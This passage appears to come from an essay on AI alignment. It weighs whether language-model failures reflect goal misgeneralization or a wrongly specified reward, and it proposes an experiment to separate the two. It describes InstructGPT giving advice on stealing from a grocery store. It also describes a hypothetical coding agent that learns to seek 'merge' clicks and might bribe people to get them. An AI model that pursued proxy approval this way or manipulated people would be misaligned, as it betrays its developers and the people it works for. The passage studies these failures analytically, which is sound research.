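The evidence from language models fits the causal explanation but doesn't confirm it. Gopher's needless question is a clear but trivial example, and it came from ten samples in a prompt. Shah and colleagues discuss a more serious case with less confidence. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Its training may have contained mostly innocent questions, for which an informative answer is also harmless. However, the people rating answers in training were told to put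 helpfulness first. If they preferred informative answers even when the questions were harmful, the reward was wrong and this wasn't goal misgeneralization.

The same doubt applies to today's agents, which write software and use other programs. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding system whose developers want it to make useful changes to their software, but it learns the goal of getting people to click "merge", the button that accepts a change. The two goals lead to the same behaviour until the system finds another way to get clicks, such as bribery. But if the system was rewarded in training for people's approval, one could equally say that the developers had rewarded the wrong thing.

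To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what training rewarded and whether the two goals ever required different behaviour during training. Langosco and colleagues knew both because they had placed every coin. People outside the company seldom know either about a commercial model. A developer could run a comparable experiment by training copies of one model with the same reward, varying only how many training tasks require different behaviour for the intended goal and the suspected one. If the bad behaviour became rarer as those tasks became more common, that would be good evidence for the causal explanation.
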